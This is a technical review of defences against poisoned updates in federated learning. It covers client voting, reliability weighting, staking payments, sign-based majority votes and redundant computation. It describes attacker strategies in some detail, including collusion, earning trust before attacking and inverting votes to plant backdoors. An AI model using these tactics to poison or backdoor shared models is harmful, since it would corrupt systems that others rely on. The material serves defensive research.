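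The filter for false reports was essential. Without it, the version with one blend per client caught only 10% of the poisoned updates in the label-flipping attack and kept 27% of the clean ones. With it, the same version caught 100% of the poisoned updates and kept 87% of the clean ones. Three different outlier detectors worked equally well. This supports the idea that a lie large enough to change a model's rank stands out in a graded report, whereas a lie about one model in a list of bits looks like an ordinary mistake.

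However, Kabir and colleagues could not compute the smallest change that achieves the attackers' goals, so they approximated it. A better attack might do more damage than the one they tested.

Scoring each class separately also helps clients with uneven data. In an experiment with 100 validators in ten groups, half of each validator's images came from its group's main class. The reports differed by an average of 0.0126 within groups and 0.0128 between groups, so a client's main class had almost no effect on its report. The differences would probably be larger if clients lacked some classes. Kabir and colleagues simulated missing scores by deleting some at random, but with uneven data, scores are missing systematically, for the classes a client lacks. If only three clients have pictures of cars, the server has to estimate everyone else's scores for cars from those three.

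The metric used in graded reports also matters. When validators reported changes in accuracy instead of loss, the server accepted 26% of the malicious blends in the label-flipping attack, up from none. Unlike loss, accuracy doesn't change when a model becomes less confident but makes the same predictions.

To achieve this robustness, FLShield discards half of the blends in every round. With one blend per client, it would lose half of the clients' contributions even if nobody attacked. Its scores also require a task with distinct classes, and Kabir and colleagues consider them difficult to extend to text generation or recommendation systems.

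## Weighting clients by estimated reliability

Majority voting counts every client equally, and stacked clustering either keeps a client's vote vector or discards it. A server that works with the same clients for many rounds can also estimate which ones are usually right and give their votes more weight.

### Estimating accuracy without the answers

The server can estimate accuracy without knowing any correct answers, because accurate clients agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones. Suppose clients err independently, and client i has accuracy pᵢ on clean and poisoned models alike. Let sᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 0 for a client that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. Two clients agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their agreement rate is

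pᵢpⱼ + (1 − pᵢ)(1 − pⱼ) = (1 + sᵢsⱼ)/2.

Doubling the agreement rate and subtracting 1 gives cᵢⱼ = sᵢsⱼ. With three clients, the server has three such products in three unknowns and can compute s₁² = c₁₂c₁₃/c₂₃.

For example, suppose clients 1 and 2 agree on 74% of items, clients 1 and 3 on 58%, and clients 2 and 3 on 56%. The products are 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12, so s₁² = 0.64 and s₁ = 0.8. Clients 1, 2 and 3 are therefore right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time. But accuracies of 10%, 20% and 40% would produce the same agreement rates. To choose between the two solutions, the server has to assume that most clients do better than chance.

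Estimating a client's reliability also takes many votes. If a 90% accurate client votes on 20 models, the server's estimate of its accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, even if the server knows the right answers. Reducing the error to 0.7 points takes 2,000 votes, or 100 rounds with 20 models each.

### The log-odds weight

Once the server knows the accuracies, probability theory determines how much each vote should count. Suppose clean and poisoned models are equally common. A vote to accept from a client with accuracy p multiplies the odds that the model is clean by p/(1 − p), and a vote to reject divides them by the same amount. Independent votes multiply, so their logarithms add. The server should therefore give each client the weight

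w = log(p/(1 − p))

and accept the model if the clients voting to accept have the larger total weight. If clean models are more common, it adds the logarithm of the prior odds to the accepting side.

The three clients above, with accuracies of 90%, 80% and 60%, have weights of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41. The second and third weights add up to only 1.79, so the server always follows the first client and is right 90% of the time. A simple majority would be right 87.6% of the time. Using the accuracies themselves as weights would give the same result as a simple majority, because 0.8 + 0.6 is more than 0.9.

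A client that guesses at random has a log-odds weight of zero. One that is usually wrong has a negative weight, so the server treats its rejections as evidence that a model is clean. An attacker who inverts every vote therefore helps the server, provided the server has estimated the attacker's accuracy correctly.

A client with a short record can have an estimated accuracy of 100%, for example after 20 correct votes out of 20, and therefore an infinite weight. Burke and Klein (2021), in *Confident in the Crowd*, avoid this by starting from a prior belief about each voter. A prior equivalent to five extra votes, three of them correct, lowers the estimate to 23/25, or 92%, and the weight to 2.4.

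### The Dawid–Skene model

Most work on this problem comes from crowdsourcing, in which many online workers label the same images or texts. The standard model, Dawid-Skene, dates from 1979. It assumes that workers err independently given the true answer, and that each worker's error rates are constant. When clients vote yes or no on models, each client has two error rates, which are how often it rejects a clean model and how often it accepts a poisoned one. A simpler "one-coin" version uses a single accuracy for each client.

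The server knows neither the truths nor the accuracies, so it alternates between them:

1. It takes the majority answer on each item as a first guess.
2. It estimates each client's accuracy as the share of its votes that match the guesses.
3. It computes new guesses using the log-odds weights.
4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 until the guesses stop changing.

The full method is an instance of the expectation-maximization (EM) algorithm and keeps a probability for each answer instead of a firm guess. It always converges, but the solution it reaches may be the best only among similar ones, so the result can depend on the starting point.

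### How a bloc comes to look reliable

Collusion violates the independence assumption. Under the model, two clients can agree on every item only if both are always right or both are always wrong. Two honest clients that are each right 80% of the time agree on only 68% of items. Colluders that send identical votes agree on every item, which the model can fit only with accuracies near 0% or 100%.

Suppose 20 clients vote on many items and the honest ones are 80% accurate. The colluders tell the truth on half of the items and all lie on the other half. If ties are decided by a coin flip, the four steps above lead to these results:

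| Colluders among 20 | Majority is right | Dawid–Skene is right |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 81% | 99% |
| 8 | 71% | 50% |

With seven colluders, the first guesses are good enough for the server to identify them. Their weight shrinks toward zero, and the server eventually counts only the honest votes. With eight, the server first estimates accuracy at 79% for the colluders and 67% for the honest clients. This gives the eight colluders a total weight of 10.7, against 8.4 for the twelve honest clients, so the colluders decide every item. In the next pass, the server estimates that the colluders are 100% accurate and that the honest clients are guessing.

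Seven colluders fail only because the server starts from the majority vote. Once colluders make up about 22% of the clients, the model fits the data better when they are treated as always right.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (Traganitis and Giannakis, 2021) reports a similar collapse in a simulation with 60 workers, 5,000 items and three possible answers. The adversaries all gave the same wrong answer on half of the items and the correct answer on the rest. As their number grew, the accuracy of Dawid–Skene quickly dropped to about 50%, the accuracy a server would get by copying the adversaries. The accuracy of majority voting declined more gradually.

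Adversaries can do damage without voting identically if they often outvote the honest workers. Burke and Klein simulated 40 ordinary workers who were right about 60% of the time, five experts who were right 85% of the time, and up to 40 adversaries who were right 15% of the time. One method weighted each worker's vote by the share of past questions on which the worker had agreed with the consensus. In an earlier test with 35 workers, this weighted majority had been right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for a simple majority. As Burke and Klein added adversaries, however, its accuracy fell the fastest of the five methods they tested, and it became less accurate than the simple majority when about 30% of the workers were adversaries.

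The stated accuracies suggest why, since the average vote becomes more likely wrong than right at an adversarial share of roughly 22% to 27%, depending on whether the experts vote. Beyond that point, agreeing with the consensus mostly means agreeing with the adversaries, so the weights amplify the error. Two of the probabilistic methods stayed accurate up to an adversarial share of about 35%. They could give negative weight to a worker who was usually wrong and consult the known experts when their estimates were uncertain.

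### Methods built for adversaries

Ma and Olshevsky (2020), in *Adversarial Crowdsourcing Through Robust Rank-One Matrix Completion*, make the accuracy estimates themselves robust. They put the products cᵢⱼ = sᵢsⱼ in a matrix with one row and one column per worker. The matrix has rank one because each entry is the product of two numbers from a single list. Some entries are missing because some pairs of workers have labeled no items in common, and a malicious worker can corrupt its whole row and column.

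Each colleague j provides an estimate cᵢⱼ/sⱼ of worker i's reliability. Honest colleagues provide similar estimates, while malicious ones can produce any value. The algorithm therefore applies the trimming rule to these estimates instead of to votes, discarding the F highest and F lowest and averaging the rest. It repeats this for all workers until the values settle. The server then combines the votes using log-odds weights.

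The guarantee depends on which workers label the same items. If the server pairs n workers at random, the algorithm tolerates a malicious share of about 1/(2 log log n) as n grows. This share falls toward zero so slowly that it is still 16% for ten billion workers. If all 20 clients vote on all items, the paper's exact condition allows at most four malicious clients. Ma and Olshevsky note that an earlier algorithm by Kleindessner and Awasthi tolerates nearly half when most workers label most items, which is closer to CrowdGuard's setting.

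In practice, the method did better than its guarantee. Ma and Olshevsky took 17 public labeling datasets, replaced randomly chosen workers with adversaries, and compared the method with majority voting and eleven published alternatives. It had the lowest error on all but one dataset, whose ordinary workers seemed unreliable to begin with. On five large datasets, it was the only method that could handle about half of the workers being corrupt. Without added adversaries, other methods did better on some of the datasets.

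Traganitis and Giannakis look for the colluding bloc directly. An honest worker's pattern of agreement with the other workers depends only on that worker's few error rates, so for yes-or-no questions, every honest worker's pattern is a combination of at most four basic patterns. Colluders agree with one another in ways that no such combination can reproduce. The algorithm tries to write each worker's pattern as a combination of other workers' patterns, and groups the workers whose patterns can be built from one another.

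This method also uses clustering, but it clusters agreement rates across many items instead of single vote vectors. The server assumes that the honest group is either the larger of the two, which requires that less than half of the clients be malicious, or the one containing a client it already trusts. It then combines the other group's answers into a single vote and adds that vote to the honest group's votes, so eight colluders would count as one client.

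Traganitis and Giannakis tested the method on six real datasets with 39 to 269 workers, again with added adversaries. With up to half of the workers malicious, it was more accurate than Ma and Olshevsky's method in most cases, although on some datasets its accuracy dipped when only 10% were adversaries. The method has two limits that matter for votes on models. Its theory assumes that adversaries have not seen the honest answers, and in simulations where adversaries imitated honest workers and lied on only a small share of the items, it put all workers in one group and detected no adversaries.

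### Reliability weights in federated learning

Yue, Jin and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning via Plurality Vote*, use reliability weights in a system called FedVote. Its clients train a neural network whose parameters can only be +1 or −1, apart from the last layer, and each client's trained parameters are its votes. A client's score for a round is the share of parameters on which it agrees with the winning side. The server updates the client's credibility by

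new credibility = β · old credibility + (1 − β) · latest score,

with β = 0.5, and weights votes in proportion to credibility. It assumes that at least half of the clients are honest.

In the main test of FedVote, 31 clients trained on unevenly distributed CIFAR-10 images, and up to 15 of them were malicious. The malicious clients inverted their votes, trained on false labels or voted at random. Accuracy fell by less than 7% under each attack, and FedVote did better than three other defenses. Without the credibility weights, it lost accuracy rapidly as the number of attackers grew.

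The agreement score detects these attackers because they lie about many parameters at once. An attacker that changes only 1% of its parameters loses at most one percentage point of credibility. Fifteen such attackers would each have almost the same weight as an honest client, and they would win on the parameters they target if just one of the 16 honest clients voted with them. FedVote's weights also penalize unreliable clients less than log-odds weights do. A client that votes at random keeps a credibility of about 0.5, although its votes contain no information.

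*RobustFed* (Tahmasebian, Lou and Xiong, 2021) applies the same idea to ordinary model updates, which consist of real numbers. The server estimates the true update as a weighted average, scores each client by how close its update is to that average, and repeats. The table shows the shared model's accuracy in an experiment on CIFAR-10 with evenly distributed data, where three of the ten clients were malicious.

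| Attack | Plain average | Median | RobustFed | RobustFed+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3% | 70.8% | 68.1% | 69.7% |
| Random noise added to updates | 10.0% | 55.0% | 44.6% | 59.7% |
| Training on flipped labels | 51.4% | 41.3% | 10.0% | 52.3% |
| Training on noisy images | 67.5% | 68.3% | 67.2% | 67.6% |

When the attackers flipped labels, RobustFed was no more accurate than random guessing among ten classes and much less accurate than a plain average. It had rated the attackers as more reliable than the honest clients. Tahmasebian and colleagues think the attackers' unusually large updates pulled the average toward them, making them appear close to the truth. RobustFed+ therefore discards clients whose reliability scores are far above or below the median. Another version adds statistics from earlier rounds and reached 51.1% accuracy under the same attack. All versions assume that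 data is evenly distributed across clients, so these results may not hold when it isn't.

### Honest for many rounds, then malicious

A reliability score is based on past votes, so an attacker can easily earn a high one before attacking. Suppose the malicious clients in a system like CrowdGuard submit only clean models for 50 rounds and vote to accept everything. If nobody else attacks, all these votes are correct. After 1,000 correct votes, and with a small allowance for uncertainty, each attacker's estimated odds of voting correctly are about 1,000 to 1, which gives a weight of 6.9. An honest client with 95% accuracy has a weight of 2.9. Six attackers can then get a poisoned model accepted even if all 14 honest clients vote to reject it, whereas a simple majority vote would reject it 14 to 6.

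In general, attackers with c times the weight of an honest client count as c times as many voters. The limit for majority voting then becomes

α/(1 − α) < (2p − 1)/c.

At p = 0.95, the tolerable malicious share falls from 47.4% with equal weights to 31% if attackers can earn double weight. Capping the weights limits this damage, but it also limits how much the server benefits from giving accurate clients more weight.

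When attackers win a vote, the server takes their answer as the truth, so it lowers its reliability estimates for the honest clients instead of the attackers.

Part of the problem is that each client has a single accuracy estimate. Fifty rounds without an attack show how often a client rejects clean models, but not how often it accepts poisoned ones. The full Dawid–Skene model estimates these two error rates separately, so a server could give a client's votes to accept no extra weight until it has seen how that client votes on poisoned models. The server could test clients by secretly submitting its own poisoned models, but attackers might recognize that these aren't theirs and vote correctly.

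Discounting old votes is another partial remedy. In FedVote, rounds more than three back determine only an eighth of a client's credibility, so a long honest record is worth little more than a short one. But the published formulas compute each round's weights from earlier rounds, so a client that turns malicious has its full weight in the round when it first attacks. It can also rebuild its credibility in a few honest rounds and attack again. If one accepted model is enough to plant a backdoor, lowering the client's weight in the next round won't prevent it.

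An attacker doesn't need a quiet period. Nine attackers that lie about one model in 20 and vote correctly on the rest are right 95% of the time. If the eleven honest clients are right 90% of the time, the attackers have a total weight of 26.5 against 24.2, so they win the vote on the model they lie about even when every honest client votes correctly.

A client that can rejoin under a new name never has to keep a reputation worse than a newcomer's, which limits how far any weighting scheme can punish it. If newcomers start with the weight of an average client, an exposed attacker can regain that weight by rejoining. If newcomers start at zero, rejoining brings no immediate influence, but honest newcomers have no influence either, and a patient attacker can build up several identities at once. New names are hard to obtain among hospitals that know one another, but in an open network anyone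 may be able to create them freely, in which case reliability weights are of little use without some control over who joins.

### Paying clients for agreement

Payments could give clients a reason to vote carefully and honestly. The server cannot pay for correct votes because it doesn't have the correct answers, but it can pay for agreement. The obvious scheme pays two clients whenever they cast the same vote, and clients can exploit it by always voting to accept.

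*Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (Witt, Toyoda and colleagues, 2026) removes this incentive by subtracting the agreement that would occur by chance. A client receives 1 if its answer matches a peer's answer on the same item. It loses 1 if its answer on a second item matches the peer's answer on a third. Two clients that always accept get 1 − 1 = 0. Clients that examine the items agree more often on the same item than on different ones, so they earn a positive amount on average.

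For yes-or-no questions with equally common answers, an honest client's expected payment per item is

(1 − 2α)(1 − 2ε)²/2,

where α is the malicious share and the malicious clients invert what they observe. This is positive only if α is below one half. At ε = 5%, it falls from 0.41 without malicious clients to 0.04 when they make up 45%.

The attackers in this calculation make the same mistakes as honest clients, then invert their answers. If they instead know the truth and always vote against it, the payment is positive only when α < 1 − 1/(2p), which is also the limit for majority voting. The scheme therefore works only under roughly the same conditions as a simple majority vote.

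The payment also shrinks when one answer is rare. Without malicious clients, it equals 2π(1 − π)(1 − 2ε)², where π is the share of poisoned models. If 5% of models are poisoned, the payment falls from 0.41 to 0.08. If none are poisoned, careful clients earn no more than lazy ones. The payment therefore works better for votes on the signs of parameters, where both answers are common, than for votes on whether a model is poisoned.

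Witt and colleagues tested the scheme mainly on such signs. When clients fine-tuned language models together, honest clients earned the most, clients that did no work earned about zero, and clients that flipped their signs earned negative amounts. In a factory inspection task with five clients and 672 images, a client with poor data earned less than the others.

### Staking tokens on a vote

*Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2023) adds penalties. Randomly chosen clients deposit tokens and vote on the newly averaged model. A program on a blockchain then returns the winning side's tokens and divides the losing side's tokens among the winners. A client that can no longer afford the deposit is permanently excluded.

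Dong and colleagues calculate that a dishonest vote loses 0.31 deposits on average, and argue that a rational malicious client will therefore vote honestly. The calculation treats every share of malicious voters from 0% to 100% as equally likely, although the paper elsewhere assumes that fewer than half of all clients are malicious. It also doesn't cover clients that behave well now in order to sabotage training later, because it counts them as honest.

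Dong and colleagues simulated 50 clients that started with 64 tokens each and trained a model to predict loan defaults. When every submitted update was honest, malicious voters lost all their tokens within about 40 rounds. In the main comparison, 40% of the clients submitted poisoned updates, and the model reached 95.5% accuracy with staking and 70.9% without it. But the researchers had all clients vote honestly in that comparison, because they considered dishonest voting already ruled out. The result therefore shows how well honest votes filter updates but doesn't test staking against dishonest voters.

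Staking can also punish honest clients that hold data the others lack. If only three of 20 clients hold the pictures that reveal a backdoor, they lose their deposits by reporting it. Clients therefore have an incentive to vote as they expect the majority to vote, even if their own tests give a different result.

Both payment schemes assume that clients want to maximize what the scheme pays them. Witt and colleagues define a client's utility as its payment minus the cost of its effort. This fits a lazy client, and paying it to test models properly can reduce honest error, but it does not fit an attacker who profits from a backdoor in a bank's fraud detector or from the exclusion of a rival hospital. Nine malicious clients that each stake eight tokens risk 72 tokens per vote, which deters them only if the attack is worth less to them than the expected loss. If they win, they also collect the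 deposits of the honest clients who voted against them. The server could demand larger deposits, but it rarely knows how much an attack is worth, and deposits large enough to stop a wealthy attacker may keep out honest clients with less money.

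## Votes on the direction of each parameter

When clients vote on which way to move a parameter, one wrong decision causes a single small step in the wrong direction, which a later round can undo, whereas one wrong decision about a whole model can plant a backdoor. Training can succeed as long as parameters move the right way more often than the wrong way. The limit on the average vote, 1 − 1/(2p), therefore matters more here than the chance of any single mistake.

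### How the majority moves the model

In signSGD, each client sends only the signs of its gradient, which it computes on a random sample of its data called a batch. For each parameter, the server adds up the votes, counting plus as 1 and minus as −1, and the parameter changes as follows:

new value = old value − η · sign(sum of votes)

Here η is the step size, for which Bernstein and colleagues suggest 0.0001. If five of seven clients vote plus, the sum is 3 and the parameter goes down by 0.0001, the same amount as if all seven vote plus.

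Voting on signs limits what one client can do. Suppose six clients have a gradient of 0.01 and a malicious seventh reports −1,000. The average is about −143, so the malicious client alone determines the direction and size of the step. In a sign vote, it only reduces the sum from 7 to 5, and the parameter moves as it would have otherwise. Even a group of attackers large enough to win the vote moves the parameter by only 0.0001 per round, though winning the same vote 10,000 times in a row would move it by 1.

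The limit also holds only if the server counts all clients equally. In *OptiVote* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025), satellites vote with pulses of light, and the receiver compares the total brightness for each sign. Satellites with better links would otherwise have more influence, so the system adjusts each satellite's transmission power to compensate. The design does not account for malicious satellites, which could presumably give their votes more weight by transmitting more brightly.

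### Attackers who choose blindly

Bernstein and colleagues proved in 2018 that signSGD converges when fewer than half of the clients are malicious, if the attackers choose how to attack before seeing their own gradients. The proof assumes that the model's error has a lower bound and changes smoothly with the parameters. Each client's gradient must be an independent estimate of the true gradient that is correct on average, with noise of limited variance. The noise distribution must also be symmetric with a single peak, which ensures that an honest vote is never more likely to be wrong than right.

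The worst a blind attacker can do is flip all its signs. It then votes correctly with probability 1 − p, so the average share of correct votes is

(1 − α)p + α(1 − p) = 1/2 + (1 − 2α)(p − 1/2).

This is above one half whenever α < 1/2 and p > 1/2, even if honest clients do only slightly better than chance.

The theorem also gives a rate. Let G be the expected size of the gradient (the sum of its entries' absolute values), averaged over all rounds. If each of n clients processes N examples in total, in √N rounds of √N examples each, then

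G² ≤ (4/√N) · [σ/((1 − 2α)√n) + C]²,

where σ is the sum of the noise levels of all parameters and C depends on the starting error and the smoothness. Halving the bound on G takes 16 times as much data per client. Attackers multiply the noise term by 1/(1 − 2α). If three of seven clients are malicious, the factor is 7, and it would take 49 times as many clients, in the same proportions, to bring the noise term back down.

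### Attackers who know the true gradient

Mengoli and colleagues keep these assumptions about the honest clients but let the attackers collude and know everything, including the true gradient and the honest votes. Such attackers still do the most harm by voting against the true sign on every parameter. An attacker can only add 1 or −1 to each sum, a vote for the true sign never makes the wrong sign more likely to win, and a vote on one parameter does not affect the count on another. Seeing the honest votes does not help the attackers, because they would vote the same way without seeing them.

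This attack produces the most wrong signs in the current round. An attacker planting a backdoor may care about only a few parameters and vote honestly on the rest, as in near-honest voting on models. But against a simple majority, those honest votes don't help the attacker on the parameters it targets.

The next step of the proof bounds the chance that a vote fails. The number of correct votes has mean μ = (1 − α)np and variance v = (1 − α)np(1 − p), and the vote fails if fewer than n/2 votes are correct. Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a random quantity falls far below its mean, gives

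P(failure) ≤ 1/(1 + (μ − n/2)²/v) ≤ √v/(2(μ − n/2)),

provided that μ is above n/2, which is the condition α < 1 − 1/(2p).

Suppose seven of 27 clients are malicious and p = 0.8. The 20 honest clients cast 16 correct votes on average, and 14 are enough to win. The looser bound on the failure rate is 36%, while the exact rate is 8.7%. Even at 36%, the parameter would take 64 steps in the right direction for every 36 in the wrong one. At 8.7%, it makes about 83% of the progress it would make if the majority were always right.

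The resulting convergence rate has the same form as the 2018 one, with 1/(1 − 2α) replaced by

√(1 − α) · (p − 1/2)/((1 − α)p − 1/2).

The published theorem and its proof have different numerators, and both contain an extra factor of 1/4 that does not follow from the earlier steps. The expression above is the proof's version without that factor, and it matches the 2018 result when no clients are malicious. The table shows how much each kind of attacker increases the noise term at p = 0.8.

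| Malicious share | Blind attackers | All-knowing attackers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 20% | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 2.5 | 4.2 |
| 35% | 3.3 | 12 |
| 40% | 5 | no guarantee |

### Why attackers gain influence as training succeeds

An honest client's accuracy depends on the signal-to-noise ratio S, which is the size of the true gradient divided by the standard deviation of the client's estimate of it. If the noise is normally distributed, the limits are as follows.

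| S | Honest accuracy p | Malicious share must be below |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97.7% | 48.8% |
| 1 | 84.1% | 40.6% |
| 0.5 | 69.1% | 27.7% |
| 0.1 | 54.0% | 7.4% |
| 0.01 | 50.4% | 0.8% |

As the model approaches a minimum of its error, the true gradient shrinks toward zero but the noise generally does not, so honest votes become close to coin flips and a few all-knowing attackers can decide the result. For small S, the tolerable malicious share is about 0.8 · S.

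Bernstein and colleagues measured this ratio while training an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with batches of 128. By about the 40th pass through the data, S fell below 1.15 for every parameter and stayed there. With normally distributed noise, the tolerable share is then below 43% for all parameters, and far lower for those with a much weaker signal. The 2025 theorem does not show this decline because it uses a single p for all parameters and rounds.

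Losing these votes does not necessarily ruin the model. For a single parameter x with error x²/2, the gradient is x. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1 and 30% of many clients are all-knowing attackers, the attackers win on average only while x is within about 0.57 of the minimum at zero. They push x away from zero, which makes the gradient larger, until the honest clients win again. The parameter hovers around 0.57 instead of reaching zero. With batches of 500, the noise is 22 times smaller and x hovers around 0.025.

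A neural network's loss has many minima, and attackers might push training toward a bad one. Neither theorem rules this out, because both guarantee only that the gradient becomes small, and it is also small near a bad minimum.

### What raises honest accuracy

Larger batches reduce the noise. Quadrupling the batch size doubles S. If S was 0.5, this raises the tolerable share of malicious clients from 28% to 41%. The convergence theorems depend on this noise reduction, since their batch size grows with the number of rounds.

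Momentum has a similar effect without extra data. In Signum, the version of signSGD that Bernstein and colleagues used in most of their experiments, each client keeps a running average of its gradients and sends the signs of that average:

new average = 0.9 · old average + 0.1 · latest gradient

If the true gradient stayed constant, this averaging would reduce the noise as much as a batch 19 times as large. It would raise a ratio of 0.1 to 0.44 and the tolerable share of malicious clients from 7% to 25%. The real gain is smaller because the gradient changes as the model trains. In *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026), clients also average their gradients over time before the server combines them with a robust rule.

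Neither remedy helps when honest clients disagree because their data is uneven. A larger batch gives each client a better estimate of its own gradient, which may have a different sign from the overall one. In the limit of very large batches, p is the share of honest clients whose own gradient has the correct sign. If that share is 60%, the vote tolerates fewer than 17% malicious clients. Near a minimum, the clients' gradients cancel out without being zero individually, so honest clients can be almost evenly split even when each estimates its own gradient accurately. Both theorems exclude this case by assuming that every client's gradient is correct on average.

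Uneven data also increases the error of rules that combine full gradients. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* cites a lower bound on this error. If a rule must withstand k malicious clients out of n, it cannot guarantee a squared error below k/(n − 2k) times the variance of the honest clients' gradients. This factor is 1/3 when four of 20 clients are malicious and 4.5 when nine are.

### Tests on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and MNIST

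Bernstein and colleagues trained ResNet-50, an image classifier, on ImageNet using seven machines. The model still learned when three of the machines (43%) inverted their signs. Training was slightly unstable at first, but a smaller step size fixed this. These attackers were blind. To withstand three all-knowing attackers, the four honest machines would have needed to vote correctly more than 87.5% of the time.

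A second test compared majority voting with Multi-Krum, which discards gradients that lie far from the others. Seven machines trained a smaller network on CIFAR-10. The attackers either multiplied their gradients by −10 or multiplied them by 10 and randomized the signs. Multi-Krum can be set to tolerate at most two attackers among seven machines, and its accuracy collapsed when there were more. The accuracy of majority voting declined more gradually. The comparison somewhat favors majority voting, which uses only the signs of the gradients and so ignores the factor of 10.

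Mengoli and colleagues tested stronger attackers on MNIST with 27 clients. The attackers pooled their gradients, took a majority vote among themselves to estimate the true signs, and all sent the opposite signs.

| Batch size | Rounds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 500 | no convergence with more than 33% malicious |
| 256 | 200 | no convergence with 48% malicious |
| 512 | 200 | convergence with up to 48% malicious |

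The results fit the theory that larger batches raise p, but they don't isolate the effect of batch size. Each setting was run only once, and clients with the largest batches processed about three times as much data as those with the smallest. The attackers also had to estimate the true gradient, and their estimates are least reliable when the signal is weak. If 13 of the 27 clients were attackers who knew the true signs and voted against them, the 14 honest clients would need an accuracy above 96% to outvote them on average.

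### Giving several clients the same data

Honest clients that process the same data with the same program get the same result. If the server assigns each piece of work to several clients, any disagreement among them must come from a faulty or malicious client. Errors by honest clients then no longer reduce the margin by which correct votes outnumber malicious ones. This works in a data center where one owner controls all the data, but usually not in federated learning.

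*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) uses this idea. In its simplest version, the server divides the clients into groups of r, and every member of a group computes the same gradient. The server takes the majority answer in each group and adds up the results. To withstand any s attackers, r must be at least 2s + 1, because all of them could be in the same group. The trained model is then identical to one trained without attackers. *DRACO* also proves that no scheme can guarantee exact recovery of the gradient sum with less repetition. With nine attackers among 20 clients, at least 19 clients would therefore have to process every piece of data.

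Sohn, Han and colleagues (2019) adapt redundancy to votes on signs in *Election Coding for Distributed Learning*. They divide the data into as many partitions as there are clients and assign each client one or more of them. Each client computes a sign for each of its partitions and sends the majority sign. The server then takes the majority of the signs it receives.

Suppose there are five clients and one attacker, and the signs for partitions 1 to 5 are +, +, −, −, −. The correct result is minus. If each client handled one partition, the vote would be 3 to 2, and one liar could reverse it. Election Coding assigns the partitions like this:

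| Client | Partitions | Signs | Honest vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | + | + |
| 2 | 2, 3, 4 | +, −, − | − |
| 3, 4 and 5 | all five | +, +, −, −, − | − |

If every client is honest, the vote is now 4 to 1 for minus, and a single liar can only reduce it to 3 to 2. The majority stays correct for any combination of signs. Clients 3, 4 and 5 see all the data, so their honest votes are always correct. Clients 1 and 2 see different partitions, and they could both be wrong only if at least three of the five partitions had the minority sign, which is impossible. At most one honest vote is therefore wrong, and one liar can raise the number of wrong votes to at most two out of five.

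The clients process 1 + 3 + 15 = 19 partitions instead of five, or 3.8 times as much data. This multiple rises quickly in larger systems. Election Coding takes 10.2 times the work to withstand three attackers among 15 clients, compared with 7 times for DRACO, although its clients send only one bit per parameter. The server is guaranteed to recover only the majority sign of the partitions, which can still differ from the sign of the true gradient.

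A version that needs less computation assigns partitions at random. It comes with no guarantee, but Sohn and colleagues found that an average of two or three partitions per client was enough to help considerably. The table shows how many minutes a classifier took to reach a target accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attackers flipped their signs. The target was 89% in the first two rows and 88% in the others.

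| Malicious clients | No redundancy | Lower redundancy | Higher redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | never reached | 287 (2.5 times the work) | 392 (3.8 times) |
| 2 of 9 | 382 | 334 (2 times) | 351 (3 times) |
| 2 of 5 | never reached | 245 (2.5 times) | 245 (3.8 times) |
| 3 of 9 | never reached | 609 (2 times) | 394 (3 times) |

Part of the gain may come from each client processing more data per round, which raises p even without overlap. In a fairer test with half the batch size, clients did only 1.25 to 1.5 times the normal work, and accuracy was still 20 to 30 percentage points higher than without redundancy.

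### Cheaper ways to check repeated work

*DETOX* (2019) takes a majority vote within small groups, so attackers can win some of the votes. The server then combines the groups' results with a robust rule such as a median. If 20% of a large population is malicious and the server forms random groups of five, attackers have a majority in only about 6% of groups. If 45% is malicious, they have a majority in 41% of groups, so the group vote barely helps.

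*Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (2022) points out that DETOX's guarantee depends heavily on the attackers being randomly distributed. An attacker who can choose which clients to corrupt does much better. With 20 clients in four groups of five, nine malicious clients can form a majority in three of the groups.

Overlapping assignments reduce this risk. *ByzShield* (2020) gives an example with six machines and four data files, where three machines process each file and each machine processes two files. Two attackers can corrupt a file's result only if both process that file. If every machine has a different pair of files, two attackers share at most one file and can corrupt at most a quarter of the results. With two fixed groups of three machines, they could corrupt half.

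The server can also settle disputes itself. *Trading Communication for Computation in Byzantine-Resilient Gradient Coding* (2023) needs only s + 1 copies of each computation, instead of 2s + 1, to tolerate s malicious clients. At least one copy is honest, so if all copies agree, they are correct. If they disagree, the server recomputes a small part of the work to identify which clients lied. The clients assigned the same computation don't need an honest majority because the server can check their answer, which it cannot do when a vote depends on private data.

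Redundancy can also help rules that average full gradients. In *Coded Robust Aggregation for Distributed Learning under Byzantine Attacks*, Li, Xiao and Skoglund (2025) give clients overlapping data so that their honest gradients become more alike, which makes malicious gradients harder to disguise. This takes less repetition than exact recovery but gives only an approximate result. *Byzantine-Robust and Communication-Efficient Distributed Training* (2026) describes the same trade-off, noting that robust rules alone leave a lasting error when data is uneven and that redundant computation can remove it but requires much more computing.

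### Weighting the sign votes

Where clients cannot share data, the server can still compare their votes across millions of parameters. In *FedSECA* (2024), Benjamin, Asokan and colleagues use these comparisons to weight each client within a single round, whereas FedVote builds up credibility over several. Two clients count as concordant if they agree on the signs of more than half of the parameters. A client's weight is

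max(0, (concordant clients − discordant clients)/all clients),

where each client counts as concordant with itself.

Suppose three of five clients are honest and broadly agree, while two attackers invert every sign. Each honest client is concordant with three clients, counting itself, and discordant with two, so its weight is 1/5. The difference is negative for the attackers, so their weight is zero and only the honest clients' votes count.

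After the weighted vote, the server averages the clients' actual gradient values for each parameter, leaving out those with the losing sign. Because averaging brings back the danger of oversized values, the server first limits each client's values to the median size. It also keeps only the largest 10% of each client's entries.

In tests of eleven aggregation rules under seven attacks on three image datasets, only FedSECA withstood every attack on CIFAR-10 and on a set of satellite images. On skin-lesion images from different hospitals, it was less accurate than plain averaging without attackers, possibly because it discards small but useful gradients. With 64 clients on CIFAR-10, it remained robust until about 48% of them were malicious.

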